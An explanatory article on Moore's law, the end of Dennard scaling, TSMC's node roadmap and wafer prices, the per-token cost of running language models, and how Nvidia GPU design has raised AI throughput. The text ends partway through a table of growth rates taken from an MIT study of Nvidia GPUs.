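# Moore's law, 3D chip stacking and when AI hardware will be cheap

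## Moore's law and the cost of running an AI model

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals, in its best-known form about every two years. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, published it in 1965. For about four decades, the doubling made computing cheaper, faster and more energy-efficient at the same time. Those improvements no longer come together, and chip makers now look for savings elsewhere, such as by stacking chips on top of one another. How soon artificial intelligence (AI) hardware becomes cheap depends on how much such methods lower the cost of running an AI model.

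### What Moore observed

A factory makes many copies of a circuit at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, then cuts the wafer into dies, each of them one chip. Defects ruin some dies, and the share that work is called the yield. If a wafer costs $10,000 to process and holds 100 dies, of which 80 work, each working die costs $125. Manufacturers call each generation of their process a node and sell it under a name such as N3 or N2. These names once referred to a length on the chip, but they no longer correspond to any physical measurement.

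Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, asked how many components, such as transistors and resistors, a maker should put on one die to minimize the cost of each. At first, the cost per component falls almost in inverse proportion to the number of components, because they share the cost of the silicon and its package. But larger circuits are more likely to be defective, and past a certain size the loss of yield outweighs the saving. At any given time, there is therefore a circuit size at which the cost per component is lowest. Moore put this size at 50 components in 1965 and, in the *1995 SPIE Speech* (1995), at about ten in 1962. The 1965 article claimed that it had been doubling roughly every year and would continue to do so for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 components by 1975. Moore had only five data points for this extrapolation, according to the Computer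 History Museum's *1965*.

Moore's law was originally about cost. A factory in 1965 could have made a circuit with more than 50 components, but each component would have cost more. By the same reasoning, a modern chip with twice as many transistors as its predecessor continues Moore's original trend only if each transistor also costs less.

Ten years later, in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) separated the growth into its sources. Complexity had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger dies accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called circuit and device cleverness, mostly ways of wasting less of the surface on wiring and on the gaps between components. Moore thought such cleverness could add at most another factor of four, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen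 to about two years by the end of the decade. Growth would then depend on larger dies and smaller components, and he saw no near-term obstacle to either.

### Dennard scaling and its end

Smaller transistors were also better transistors, for a reason that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out in 1974. A transistor is a switch, and each time a circuit switches, it charges or drains the wires attached to it. The power that this takes follows a simple relation:

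power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Capacitance measures how much charge the wires hold at a given voltage, and frequency is the number of switching cycles per second. Dennard's method was to shrink all dimensions and voltages by the same factor, typically 1.4 per generation. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) goes through the arithmetic. Twice as many circuits fit into the same area. Each circuit has 1/1.4 of its old capacitance, the square of its voltage is halved, and it can switch 1.4 times as often. These changes cancel out (2 × 1/1.4 × 1/2 × 1.4 = 1), so a square millimetre of silicon draws the same power as before while doing 2.8 times as much switching.

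The recipe failed in the mid-2000s because voltages could not keep falling. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the amount depends on its threshold voltage, the level at which it turns on. To keep circuits fast, designers had to lower the threshold along with the supply voltage. Each tenth of a volt cut from the threshold multiplies the leakage by about ten, according to the National Research Council. The industry could ignore the leakage for decades because thresholds started at around 0.8 volts. Around the 130- and 90-nanometre nodes, leakage began to add noticeably to the whole chip's power use, and voltages nearly stopped falling.

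With the voltage stuck, the same multiplication gives 2 instead of 1, so a new generation run at full speed would draw twice the power per square millimetre. Processors were already close to 130 watts, about the most that air cooling can remove, so designers stopped raising clock speeds. This ended the speedup that unmodified programs had gained from each new chip. Manufacturers began to put several slower processor cores on one die, which saves energy. The Pentium 4, for example, was about six times as fast as the older i486 would have been in the same technology, but drew 23 times the power. Extra cores help only with work that can be split into parallel parts.

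Moore's law is distinct from Dennard scaling, though people often conflate them. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that chips with ever more transistors would have melted without Dennard's rules. That holds for chips on which all the transistors run at full speed. Transistor counts kept rising after voltages stopped falling, but designers could no longer run every added transistor at an ever higher clock rate. This limit affected AI less than most software because the arithmetic in an AI model splits easily into parts that can run in parallel. Most models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with thousands of simple arithmetic units working side by side.

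### What happens when a language model runs

A language model consists largely of weights, billions of numbers that its developer sets during training and does not change afterward. Running the trained model is called inference. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes two phases of inference. In prefill, the processor works through all the tokens of the prompt at once. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, since each new token depends on those before it. A key-value cache stores the intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the processor doesn't have to recompute them.

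Prefill is usually limited by the speed of arithmetic, because the processor fetches each weight from memory once and uses it for every token of the prompt. Decode for a single user is limited by memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the processor can read per second, because the processor must fetch all the weights again for each token and does little arithmetic with them.

Operators get around this by batching, that is, by decoding for many users in the same step, so that one reading of the weights serves them all. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, one processor and short texts:

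time per step = the larger of (bytes of weights ÷ memory bandwidth) and (2 × number of weights × users ÷ FLOP/s)

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a number with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A hypothetical processor reads 4 trillion bytes and performs 1,000 trillion FLOP each second, and it runs a model with 100 billion weights of one byte each. For each token, reading the weights takes 25 milliseconds and the arithmetic for one user takes 0.2 milliseconds, so a lone user gets 40 tokens a second while the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Fifty users also get 40 tokens a second each, or 2,000 in total, because each reading of the weights serves all of them. At 125 users, the reading and the arithmetic take the same time and the total reaches 5,000 tokens a second. Adding more users after that slows each user down without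 raising the total.

The formula leaves out the key-value cache, which users in a batch cannot share because each has a different conversation. Feng, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured the cache's effect on very long answers in *SnowballCost*. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B-1M, took 1.8 times as long to write a million tokens as its speed over the first 131,000 would suggest. The cache has only a slight effect on ordinary chat.

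### The cost of a token

The cost of inference follows from one identity:

cost per token = (hardware cost per second + power cost per second) ÷ tokens per second

Hardware cost per second is the purchase price spread over the machine's working life. Careful accounts also include maintenance and a share of the building's cost. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) put the total five-year cost of a server with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs at $1.013 million, or about $23 an hour, including power and cooling. They divide this by the number of tokens they measured to get a cost per token. Power usually costs less than hardware. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a large data centre of Nvidia GB200 systems costs $8.5 million a year per megawatt. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, a megawatt running all year uses about $0.7 million of electricity before cooling.

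The complete machine with the invented processor costs $56,000 and lasts four years, which comes to $1.60 an hour. It draws 2 kilowatts including cooling, so at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, power adds $0.20 an hour, for a total of $1.80. With 50 users, it produces 7.2 million tokens an hour, at 25 cents per million. The table shows three improvements made one at a time, with the processor's transistors assumed to account for $7,000 of the purchase price.

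| | Hardware, per hour | Power, per hour | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original machine | $1.60 | $0.20 | 2,000 | 25 cents |
| Transistors at half the price | $1.50 | $0.20 | 2,000 | 23.6 cents |
| Memory twice as fast | $1.60 | $0.20 | 4,000 | 12.5 cents |
| Chip that needs half the power | $1.60 | $0.10 | 2,000 | 23.6 cents |

Cheaper transistors lower only the part of the hardware cost that pays for transistors. A more efficient chip lowers the power cost. Faster memory does much more in this example because it raises the number of tokens that both costs are divided by. It would do nothing for a machine with 250 users, where arithmetic takes 50 milliseconds a step and reading the weights still takes 25, but doubling the FLOP/s there would halve the cost per token. Efficiency can also matter more than the table shows, because an operator whose site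 is limited by cooling or electricity supply can install more chips if each one needs less power.

The number of users affects the cost per token more than any of these improvements. The invented machine costs $12.50 per million tokens with one user and $0.10 with 125 users. Real machines behave similarly. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, ran the open model Mixtral 8x7B on two Nvidia H100 GPUs at cloud rental prices. A million output tokens cost $15.25 at one request a second and $0.87 at 25 requests a second. A different rent would change both costs but not their ratio of 17.5.

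Feng and colleagues use the identity in reverse, dividing a machine's cost per second by the price of a token to get the speed at which a provider breaks even. At $1 per million tokens, the invented machine would have to produce 500 tokens a second to break even. Competition seems to hold prices fairly close to cost, at least for open models that any company may serve. Erdil compared a somewhat fuller version of the formula with 2024 prices for two Llama 3 models and found that providers appeared to charge less than twice what they would pay to rent the GPUs.

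### Purchase price, energy use and price per task

Cheap AI hardware can mean a low purchase price, low energy use or a low price per task, and these need not move together.

The purchase price matters most to people who want to own the machine. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) treats it as a single upfront payment, followed by monthly electricity bills, and assumes that an office uses its machine for 160 of the roughly 730 hours in a month. On that schedule, the invented machine's hardware cost rises from $1.60 to $7.30 per hour of use, and a million tokens cost $1.04 instead of 25 cents, even with all 50 users present during working hours. A household with one user would pay far more per token. Shared machines in data centres therefore have a large cost advantage that better chips do not remove.

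The hypothetical machine uses one joule per token when serving 50 users. The electricity for a single exchange costs very little. Epoch AI estimates that a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot uses less energy than running a microwave oven for ten seconds, which would cost less than 0.03 cents at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Energy use matters more for the total demand of data centres and for small devices such as phones, which become too hot to hold if they use more than a few watts.

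The price of a task is the number of tokens it uses multiplied by the price per token. Wani and colleagues point out that reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, can use orders of magnitude more tokens than ordinary models on the same problem. A task can therefore become more expensive even when the price per token falls.

Human-level inference means running an AI model that does a skilled person's cognitive work at about human speed or faster. The cost of training the model is separate. The definition includes speed because a model that took a month to do an afternoon's work would replace little of that work. DeepSeek's R1-0528, a reasoning model from 2025, used an average of 23,000 tokens per problem on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. At 40 tokens a second, that takes just under ten minutes, and contestants have twelve minutes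 per problem. At the hypothetical machine's 25 cents per million tokens, the answer would cost about half a cent. A firm that rents its computing could already call that cheap, but someone who wanted to run the model at home would first have to spend $56,000 on a machine.

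## How transistor scaling slowed and what a transistor costs now

The purchase price of an AI machine depends partly on what its transistors cost. For decades, chip makers lowered that cost by making transistors smaller. Each new generation of manufacturing technology, or node, fitted about twice as many onto a wafer that cost only a little more. The newest nodes fit only 15 to 20% more, and sources disagree on whether wafer prices have risen by about as much or by far more. Most of the figures are for Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips designed by other firms, such as Apple and Nvidia. PhoneArena put TSMC's share of the contract chipmaking market at 70% in 2025.

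### Why shrinking became harder

Leakage stopped voltages from falling in the mid-2000s, and further shrinking made the leakage worse. Current in a transistor flows through a strip of silicon called the channel, and an electrode called the gate switches it on and off. In the flat transistors of that time, the gate lay on top of the channel and controlled only its upper part well, so more current leaked through underneath as channels became shorter. Manufacturers responded with the FinFET, in which the channel is a thin upright fin and the gate wraps around three sides of it. FinFETs leaked less but took more steps to make.

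Static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory on the processor that holds the data it is about to use, then stopped shrinking. A standard SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors, which must match closely for the cell to hold its value. Random differences between transistors matter more as they shrink, so a much smaller cell would be unreliable. Zvi Or-Bach, head of the 3D chip company MonolithIC 3D, wrote in Semiconductor Digest that the cell stopped shrinking at the 5-nanometre node.

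When SRAM doesn't shrink, the density of the whole chip rises more slowly. Suppose that logic, the circuits that calculate, fills half of a die and SRAM fills the other half. A new node that halves the area of the logic but not the SRAM shrinks the die by only a quarter, so the number of transistors per square millimetre rises by a third instead of doubling. SRAM now fills two-thirds of the die, and the same improvement in logic at the next node adds only 20%. Apple's phone processors have followed a similar pattern. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's wafer pricing now $18,000 for a 3nm wafer*, which reports data from the analyst Ben Bajarin, gives density gains of 86% and 69% for the chips that moved to the 10- and 7-nanometre nodes. Gains on recent chips are much smaller, mainly because of SRAM.

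Printing the patterns also became more expensive. A lithography machine shines light through a photomask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer, onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. For years the industry used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. To print features far smaller than that, it had to split one layer's pattern across several masks and expose the wafer several times. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can often print the same layer in one exposure. But air and glass absorb it, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and each costs well over $100 million.

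These difficulties began to show in wafer prices after 2014. According to estimates in HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive*, a wafer on the newest node cost $2,000 in 2004, and a 28-nanometre wafer cost $3,000 in 2014. A 7-nanometre wafer cost $10,000 in 2018, and a 5-nanometre wafer cost $16,000 in 2020.

EUV accounts for little of the latest increase. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Suspends New 3nm Kick-offs, Steers Customers to 2nm* (2026) cites industry sources who say that N2 needs only a few more EUV layers than N3. They point instead to the new transistor, which is suspended while the manufacturer coats it on all sides with insulator and metal. This coating requires atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film one layer of atoms at a time, and the film has to be even and free of defects.

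New manufacturing steps need new machines. Bajarin (2026) estimates in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* that a factory for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at N5 and costs $28 to $30 billion at N2 and its successor A16. Manufacturers could reuse 60 to 70% of their equipment at the last major transition, but Bajarin says this share is falling sharply at the newest nodes. These figures are a consultancy's estimates and don't come from TSMC's accounts.

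### New transistors and new lithography

N2 replaces the fin transistor with a gate-all-around transistor, which TSMC calls a nanosheet transistor. Its channel consists of several thin horizontal sheets of silicon, stacked one above another, with the gate around all four sides of each. This gives the gate better control of the channel and reduces leakage, so the transistor can run at a lower voltage or switch faster at the same one. The main benefit is therefore in energy. N2P, an improved N2, is expected to deliver 18% more performance than N3E, the standard version of N3, at the same power, or 36% better energy efficiency at the same speed (Sims, *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*).

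A16 uses backside power delivery, which puts the power wires on the back of the wafer. On an ordinary chip, they share the layers above the transistors with the signal wires. Moving them leaves more room for signal wires on the front and gives the current a shorter path, so less voltage is lost. It also adds manufacturing steps, because the manufacturer has to turn the wafer over and grind away most of its silicon to reach the back. PhoneArena reports a gain of 8 to 10% in speed, or a 15 to 20% reduction in power.

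TSMC has announced nodes up to 2029. The table's gains for A14 come from TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and those for N2U and A13 come from its A13 announcement (TSMC, 2026). All are TSMC's own figures, and customers usually get either the speed gain or the power saving, not both.

| Node | Volume production | Main change | Stated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
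| N2 | late 2025 | gate-all-around transistors | about 15% more transistors per area than N3E |
| N2P | second half of 2026 | improved N2 | 18% faster than N3E, or 36% more efficient |
| A16 | 2027 | backside power | 8–10% faster, or 15–20% less power |
| N2U | 2028 | improved N2P | 3–4% faster than N2P, or 8–10% less power; 2–3% denser |
| A14 | 2028 | second-generation nanosheets | 10–15% faster than N2, or 25–30% less power; almost 20% denser |
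| A13 | 2029 | A14 shrunk slightly | 6% less area than A14 |
| A12 | 2029 | A14 with backside power | none in figures |

*TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported in April that TSMC's A16 process, due in 2026, had slipped by a year. TSMC now develops processes on two tracks, according to van Gerven's *TSMC maps dual-track roadmap to 2029 with A12, A13 and N2U* (2026). Consumer chips get a new process every year, with the emphasis on cost and on reusing existing designs. AI and other high-performance chips get one every two years, with backside power. Cost is a lower priority on this second track, which the densest AI chips will use.

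The largest density gain in the table is A14's 20%, compared with 100% for a doubling. Silicon Semiconductor's *Unleashing the intelligence revolution* (2026) gives a slightly higher gain of about 23% for A14's logic alone.

A larger step could come from the complementary field-effect transistor (CFET). Almost every digital circuit pairs n-type and p-type transistors, which today lie side by side. A CFET stacks one on top of the other, so the pair takes up less of the wafer's surface without either transistor shrinking. According to Silicon Semiconductor, TSMC has used CFETs to make simple test circuits and SRAM cells about 30% smaller than comparable nanosheet cells. If those cells could go into production, SRAM would start shrinking again. Intel (2023) showed stacked transistors combined with backside power. But no node on TSMC's roadmap to 2029 uses CFETs, so its customers cannot expect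 them before 2030.

High-NA lithography improves the printing and leaves the transistor as it is. The smallest feature that a machine can print in one exposure is

smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Here k depends on the process, and the numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather. Present EUV machines have an NA of 0.33. High-NA machines have an NA of 0.55, which makes the smallest feature 40% smaller, so one exposure can replace two or more. However, they print only half as large an area at a time, which is too small for the biggest AI dies unless the manufacturer prints each die in two halves that meet exactly. ASML and TSMC want to solve this with photomasks twice as long. *TSMC, ASML's 2031 photomask target puts High NA EUV suppliers on the clock* (Huang, 2026) gives 2033 as the date for full readiness.

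High-NA EUV machines have so far been too expensive to save money. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told shareholders in June 2026 that the company had bought some but was not using them in production because of their cost, according to CNA's *魏哲家：台積有買High-NA EUV 暫未量產因成本高* (2026). TSMC now plans to use them from 2030. Wei's reason is that the technology should be mature by then and its cost low enough for volume production, according to 张's *台积电法说会* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's October earnings call.

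### The price of a transistor on N3 and N2

What a chip designer pays for a transistor follows from a short formula:

cost per transistor = wafer price ÷ working transistors per wafer

The number of working transistors on a wafer is the transistor density multiplied by the usable area and the yield. If an N3 wafer costs $20,000 and produces 500 working dies with 20 billion transistors each, about as many as in Apple's A18 Pro phone processor, it holds 10 trillion working transistors at $2.00 per billion. An N2 wafer with 15% higher density and the same yield would hold 11.5 trillion, so N2 lowers the cost per transistor only if its wafers cost less than $23,000, or 15% more than N3 wafers.

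TSMC negotiates prices privately, so nobody outside the industry knows what an N2 wafer costs. In 2025 several outlets reported $30,000, which is 50% or more above N3. PhoneArena then described a rival report from Taiwan that put the increase at only 10 to 20%, which would mean $22,000 to $24,000. It also cited a third report that N2 costs $30,000 but N3 already costs $25,000 to $27,000.

| N3 wafer | N2 wafer | N3, per billion transistors | N2, per billion transistors | Change |
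|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $30,000 | $2.00 | $2.61 | +30% |
| $20,000 | $24,000 | $2.00 | $2.09 | +4% |
| $20,000 | $22,000 | $2.00 | $1.91 | −4% |
| $25,000 | $30,000 | $2.50 | $2.61 | +4% |
| $27,000 | $30,000 | $2.70 | $2.61 | −3% |

Whether transistors get cheaper depends on the disputed price. If the price rises by 50%, transistors become much more expensive, for the first time in a major change of node. If it rises by 10 to 20%, the cost per transistor stays within a few percent of where it was, and a small difference in yield can determine whether it rises or falls. For example, if 80% of the dies work on N3 and only 75% on N2, the 4% saving in the third row becomes a 2% increase.

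Later reports support the third version. TrendForce's sources said in January 2026 that N2 cost much more than N3P but less than the rumoured $30,000 a wafer. By August, N2 wafers started at $30,000, 10 to 20% more than N3 wafers, according to 董's *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？*. Both sides of the original dispute were therefore partly right. A transistor now costs about the same on either node, but about 30% more than it did when N3 wafers sold for $20,000, because N3's price has risen.

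The formula leaves out the cost of designing the chip. HWCooling cites an estimate of up to $725 million for developing a 2-nanometre chip and getting it ready for production. At that upper figure, development adds $7.25 to the cost of each chip if the company sells 100 million, and $725 if it sells one million. Only products with very large sales or very high prices can recover that cost.

### Flat, falling or rising since 28 nanometres

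Some engineers think that transistors stopped getting cheaper long before N2. Or-Bach argued in 2014 that the decline had ended at the 28-nanometre node, which TSMC brought into mass production around 2012. Milind Shah of Google reached the same conclusion in a 2023 course at the IEDM, the industry's main conference on transistors. Each generation used to cut the cost of a transistor by about 30%, but Shah wrote on a slide that this scaling "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat gen over gen". Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports that Shah measured the cost of 100 million gates, the small groups of transistors that each carry out one logical operation, and found that it had risen slightly since 2012.

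Apple's chips, by contrast, suggest that the price per transistor kept falling. Between the A7 of 2013, made on a 28-nanometre process, and the A18 Pro of 2024, made on a 3-nanometre one, the wafer price in Bajarin's data rose from $5,000 to $18,000. The number of transistors rose from 1 billion to 20 billion on dies of similar size. At equal yield, the price per transistor therefore fell by a factor of more than five, or about three using HWCooling's lower price of $3,000 for a 28-nanometre wafer. Over the six steps from 28 to 3 nanometres, the average multiplier per generation was 0.75 or 0.82, a slower decline than 0.7.

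The two accounts are hard to reconcile. PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* questioned how the claim could be right, and Or-Bach's account gives no wafer prices or yields to check it against. Google designs large AI chips, which suffer more than phone chips from low yield on a new process, and that may explain part of the gap. Or-Bach also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since MonolithIC 3D sells an alternative to shrinking. The Apple figures come from an unofficial supply-chain report, and Apple may pay less than other customers. Still, a 3-nanometre wafer would have to cost $60,000 to $100,000 for the price per transistor to be flat, and no report gives a price near that. The evidence that the price kept falling down to N3, though more slowly, is better than the evidence that it stopped falling at 28 nanometres.

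Bajarin now sides with the pessimists on transistor costs after N3. His cost model for a large AI die gives about $5.40 per billion transistors at N5 and about $11 at A16, where the plausible range runs from the high single digits to the low teens. He describes the cost as nearly flat up to N3E and rising from N2 onward.

Both figures are far above the $2.00 in the example, largely because of the size of the die. If a wafer has an average of one defect per 10 square centimetres, scattered at random, about 90% of one-square-centimetre dies have no defects. For eight-square-centimetre dies, which are close to the largest a machine can print, the share is only 45%, so a working transistor costs twice as much. Designers recover some of the loss by switching off the faulty parts of a die and selling it with the rest working.

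Bajarin puts more weight on the direction of transistor costs than on their level, but even the direction depends on the price of an A16 wafer, which is unpublished. A16 packs transistors more densely than N5, so at equal yield the cost per transistor can double only if an A16 wafer costs more than $32,000, twice the price of an N5 wafer. Sims and HWCooling report a possible price of $45,000, which would fit the model. That would be 50% above N2, however, and forecasts of a similar increase from N3 to N2 turned out too high when measured against what N3 cost by then.

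### What TSMC charges and what it spends

All these calculations use the prices TSMC charges its customers. Bajarin calls his model's result a cost to manufacture, but it includes TSMC's profit because the wafer price is one of the inputs. TSMC's accounts give some evidence on the separate question of whether transistors have become harder to make.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after production costs. TSMC (2021) forecast a margin of about 50% for the third quarter of 2021. TSMC (2026) reported 59.9% for 2025, and the margin reached 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to 张. Production costs therefore fell from about $50 of every $100 in revenue to about $34 in five years. At those average margins, a $20,000 wafer in 2021 and a $30,000 wafer in 2026 would both have cost about $10,000 to make. Averages hide differences between nodes, and exchange rates and fuller factories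 also affect the margin. But if rising costs had driven TSMC's price increases, its margin would not have risen by 16 percentage points.

The clearest case is N3, whose wafer price may have risen from about $20,000 to $25,000 or more even though it was still the same generation of technology. 董 reports that TSMC raised the price of some N3 wafers by up to 15% in mid-2026 because demand exceeded supply. In July, TSMC said N3 supply was so short that it was adding three factories and converting N5 equipment to make more.

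N2, however, is expensive to make for now. TSMC expected it to lower the company's gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026. In the third quarter, N2 brought in only 8% of wafer revenue. For such a small share to lower the average that much, N2's own margin must be about 40 to 50 points below that of the other nodes, or between 20 and 32%. A $30,000 wafer would then cost TSMC roughly $20,000 to $24,000. This is a rough calculation, but it fits a node in its first year, when the cost of new factories is spread over few wafers. TSMC plans to more than double N2's capacity in 2027, which should lower the cost of each wafer.

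How far the price can fall depends on the cost of the equipment. A factory with a capacity of 50,000 wafers a month makes 3 million wafers in five years, a usual period for writing off the machines. Spread over those wafers, Bajarin's construction costs come to about $5,300 per wafer at N5 and $9,300 to $10,000 at N2. That increase of $4,000 to $4,700 accounts for only about a third of the $14,000 price difference between a $16,000 N5 wafer and a $30,000 N2 wafer. Extra materials and process steps account for some of the rest, and TSMC's higher margin accounts for much of it once N2 is mature.

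TSMC could therefore cut its prices substantially and still make money, but it has little reason to. Wei said in July that demand would probably stay very strong until 2029 or 2030. A new node takes five to seven years to develop and bring to volume, so a competitor cannot quickly meet that demand, and Samsung has raised its own prices. *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) describes a reported plan to raise 2027 prices by 5 to 10% on advanced nodes, and by a further 10 to 15% for customers who want more AI chip capacity than they first ordered. The basic increase alone would raise the price of a billion N2 transistors in the example from $2.61 to between $2.74 and $2.87. In November, *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (TechSpot, 2026) reported that Taiwanese chip designers had begun to receive notices of price increases.

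Buyers of AI chips accept this because the new transistors use less energy and the processor die is only a small part of an AI chip's cost. In the hypothetical $56,000 machine, which contains $7,000 worth of transistors and draws 2 kilowatts, transistors that cost 30% more add $2,100 to the price, or 6 cents an hour over four years. If they cut the whole machine's power by 30%, they save 6 cents an hour in electricity, so the owner breaks even, or comes out well ahead at a site that is short of electricity.

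## How chip design kept AI processors improving

Between 2016 and 2024, the number of transistors on Nvidia's largest dies rose about sevenfold, from 15 billion on the P100 to 104 billion on each of the B200's two dies. Nvidia's stated peak speed for AI arithmetic rose about a thousandfold, from 19 trillion to 20,000 trillion FLOP/s. Changes in design account for most of the difference between the two increases. Some reduced the resources needed for each calculation, others only made the chip bigger, and few can be repeated.

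The thousandfold gain is known as Huang's law, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) points out that the figure compares the old chip's speed on 16-bit numbers with the new chip's speed on 4-bit numbers. If speed grows in proportion to the number of transistors, the gain splits roughly as follows.

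| Change from P100 to B200 | Gain | Can it happen again? |
|---|---|---|
| More transistors per die | 7× | slowly, and at higher wafer prices |
| Matrix units and slightly higher clock speeds | 10× | mostly not |
| 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 4× | two more halvings at most, with less accuracy |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2× | only by removing more of the model |
| Two dies instead of one | 2× | yes, but silicon and power double too |

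### Matrix units

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is multiplication of matrices, which are tables of numbers. An ordinary GPU core does one multiplication and one addition at a time. For each step, the chip has to read an instruction, fetch the numbers and write back the result. Together these take far more energy than the arithmetic.

A matrix unit spreads this overhead over many calculations. Nvidia's first, the 2017 tensor core, multiplied two 4×4 matrices and added a third in one clock cycle. Multiplying the two matrices takes 64 multiplications, but they hold 32 numbers, so the unit fetches each number once and uses it four times.

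The V100, the first GPU with tensor cores, had only 38% more transistors than the P100, at almost the same density. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) lists a peak FP16 speed of 21 trillion FLOP/s for the P100 and 125 trillion for the V100, which was five times as fast per watt.

Later tensor cores multiply larger matrices, but each increase in size saves less energy because less overhead remains. Suppose the overhead of one calculation takes 20 units of energy and the arithmetic takes 1. Sharing the overhead among 64 calculations cuts the total per calculation from 21 units to 1.3. Sharing it among 512 cuts it only to 1.04.

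Nvidia also made room for tensor cores by cutting circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations often need but AI does not. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's best GPUs peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since. The B300 of 2025 has so few 64-bit units that the researchers left it out of their main 64-bit trend, so Nvidia can free little more space this way.

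### Shorter numbers

Computers store a number with a fractional part as a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size, and fraction bits that set its exact value. Each format's name gives its total number of bits. Fewer fraction bits mean coarser rounding.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.000006% |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.05% |
| FP8 (common version) | 4 | 3 | 6% |
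| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 20% |

Halving the number of bits in each number usually doubles a chip's speed, because the same wires carry twice as many numbers and each multiplier needs less space. It also halves the memory a model takes up. On the hypothetical $56,000 machine with 50 users, switching from one-byte weights to FP4 therefore has the same effect as doubling the memory speed, and cuts the cost of a million tokens from 25 cents to 12.5.

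Language models tolerate coarse rounding well because each result is a sum of thousands of products whose errors partly cancel. But going from FP32 to FP4 took three halvings of the number of bits, and only two more are possible. Four bits can encode 16 values, which FP4 uses for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. Two bits can encode four values, and one bit can encode two.

Even those last two halvings would shrink numbers by a total factor of three instead of four, with a large loss of accuracy. To make FP4 accurate enough, chips multiply each small block of numbers by a shared scale factor. Nvidia's version stores one 8-bit factor for every 16 numbers, so each number takes 4.5 bits. With the same factors, two-bit numbers would take 2.5 bits and one-bit numbers 1.5. Del Sozzo and colleagues call further reductions implausible on physical and functional grounds, and for that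 reason reject Huang's law as a guide to future progress.

### Sparsity and extra dies

Since 2020, Nvidia's tensor cores have been able to skip some multiplications by zero. If at least two of every four consecutive weights are zero, the chip multiplies only the other two, which doubles its peak speed. Ordinary models don't meet this condition, so to get the speedup, developers must force half of the weights to zero, usually with extra training to recover lost accuracy. A stricter rule could double the speed again, but it would leave the model with only a quarter of its weights.

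Nvidia also made its dies larger until it reached the limit of what a lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 858 square millimetres. The V100, released in 2017, measured 815 square millimetres. In the 2024 Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, Nvidia began joining two dies of nearly the maximum size. It had put two dies on one board before, on the K80 for example, but the link between them was slow. Blackwell's link is fast enough for programs to treat the pair as one GPU.

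Adding a second die doubles the speed of what Nvidia sells as one chip, but it also doubles the silicon and roughly doubles the power, so the price of a calculation hardly changes. Speed per chip therefore overstates how much cheaper AI hardware has become, and speed per dollar and per watt are better measures.

### What the MIT study measured

Del Sozzo and colleagues, who work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected data on 102 Nvidia datacenter GPUs, from the Tesla C870 of 2007 to the B300. For each they recorded the theoretical peak speed, the size and bandwidth of the memory, the price at release and the rated power. They then fitted an exponential curve to each quantity:

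value = a × e^(b × year)

The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ b, or about 0.69 ÷ b. It was calculated once for all the GPUs and once for only the fastest GPU of each year.

| | All GPUs, growth per year | Doubling time | Fastest GPUs, growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 62% | 1.4 years | 69% |
| FP32 speed | 51% | 1.7 years | 58% |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years | 30% |
| Release price | 15% | 5.0 years | 23% |
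| Rated power | 5% | 15 years | 9% |
| FP16 speed per dollar | 41% | 2.0 years | 38% |
| FP16 speed per watt | 55% | 1.6 years | 55% |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 8% | 9.2 years | 6% |

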